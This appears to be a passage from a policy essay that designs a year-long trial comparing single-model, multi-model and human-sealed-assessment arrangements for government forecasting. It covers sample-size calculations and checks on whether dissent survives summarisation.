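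The test for preserved dissent is probably the most useful for the effort it takes. It can be done in a few minutes, has a clear answer, and checks the step where a summariser can undo every earlier safeguard. Its weakness is acceptable as long as someone also scores the forecasts.

Wargames come closest to a real decision because people have to act on the advice. But with teams of about five, as in the Taiwan wargame, detecting a rise in good decisions from 50 to 65 per cent would take about 1,700 experts. A smaller wargame can't reliably show which advisory system leads to better decisions, but it is still worth running to discover problems that nobody thought to measure, such as leaders skipping the dissent under pressure.

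### A trial of three arrangements

A government could use these measures to compare three arrangements: one model, several models, and several models with a sealed human assessment. Twenty-four teams of three officials might answer 240 questions over a year, such as whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. All the questions would concern future events, so the answers could not be in any model's training data.

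Three teams would answer each question, each using a different arrangement, and every team would rotate through all three. The same chance events would then affect all three arrangements on each question, and the rotation would keep a skilled team from giving any one arrangement an advantage. The trial should run alongside normal work, with former officials playing the leader, so that no real decision depends on it.

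The arrangements should differ only in the features being tested. Every team would have the same documents, the same amount of time and nine model answers. In the first arrangement, all nine answers would come from the model with the best record. In the other two, models from three developers would supply three answers each. If the number of answers weren't fixed, the arrangements with several models might do better simply because they produced more answers.

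An analyst on every team would also give a probability. In the first two arrangements, the analyst would read the models' answers first. In the third, the analyst would record a sealed probability, with reasons, before seeing those answers, and could then revise it. All three arrangements would therefore involve the same amount of human work, and the third would test whether recording an independent judgement improves the result. Each team would send one page to the former official playing the leader, who would give a final probability for scoring.

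The number of questions depends on how much the scores vary. Let d be the improvement in the Brier score that the trial should detect, and let s be the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between two arrangements' scores. The number needed is about

n = 9.5 × (s ÷ d)²

The multiplier is 9.5 because the trial makes two main comparisons, several models against one and sealed assessments against none, so each needs a stricter threshold. If s is 0.15 and d is 0.03, the trial needs about 238 questions. An improvement of 0.03 would be substantial, since it is about a sixth of the score of the models in Spiro's study. The value of s is a guess, which the organisers should replace with an estimate from a pilot of perhaps 40 questions. They should also spread the questions across many countries, because twenty questions about one war provide much less evidence than twenty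 about different disputes.

A second part of the trial would use invented cases. Thirty-four cases with five false assumptions in each would give every arrangement 170 chances to catch an error, enough to detect a rise in the share caught from 50 to 65 per cent if the errors were independent. Errors within one case won't be fully independent, so 34 is a minimum. Each case would also include one agency with a well-supported minority view, and the former official would have to say who disagreed and why after reading the final page. This would add only four or five cases to each team's year.

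Before the trial starts, the government should write down what it will do with each result. If several models are no more accurate than one, it might still keep a second supplier in case the first withdraws, but officials should stop citing agreement between models as a reason for confidence. If sealed assessments help the stand-in leaders notice dissent but don't make their forecasts more accurate, the government must decide whether that benefit is worth the analysts' time. After the trial, it should publish the questions and scores where secrecy allows, so that people who did not design the system can check them.

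Developers will probably replace some of the models during the year, which is one reason Pozniak and Sania recommend repeated testing. The trial can still work if all the teams switch on the same day, because the organisers could still compare the three arrangements on each question using the models available at the time. They should also compare the results before and after each switch. If sealed assessments help with the first models but not with their replacements, the year's average would be a poor guide to what the government should do next.
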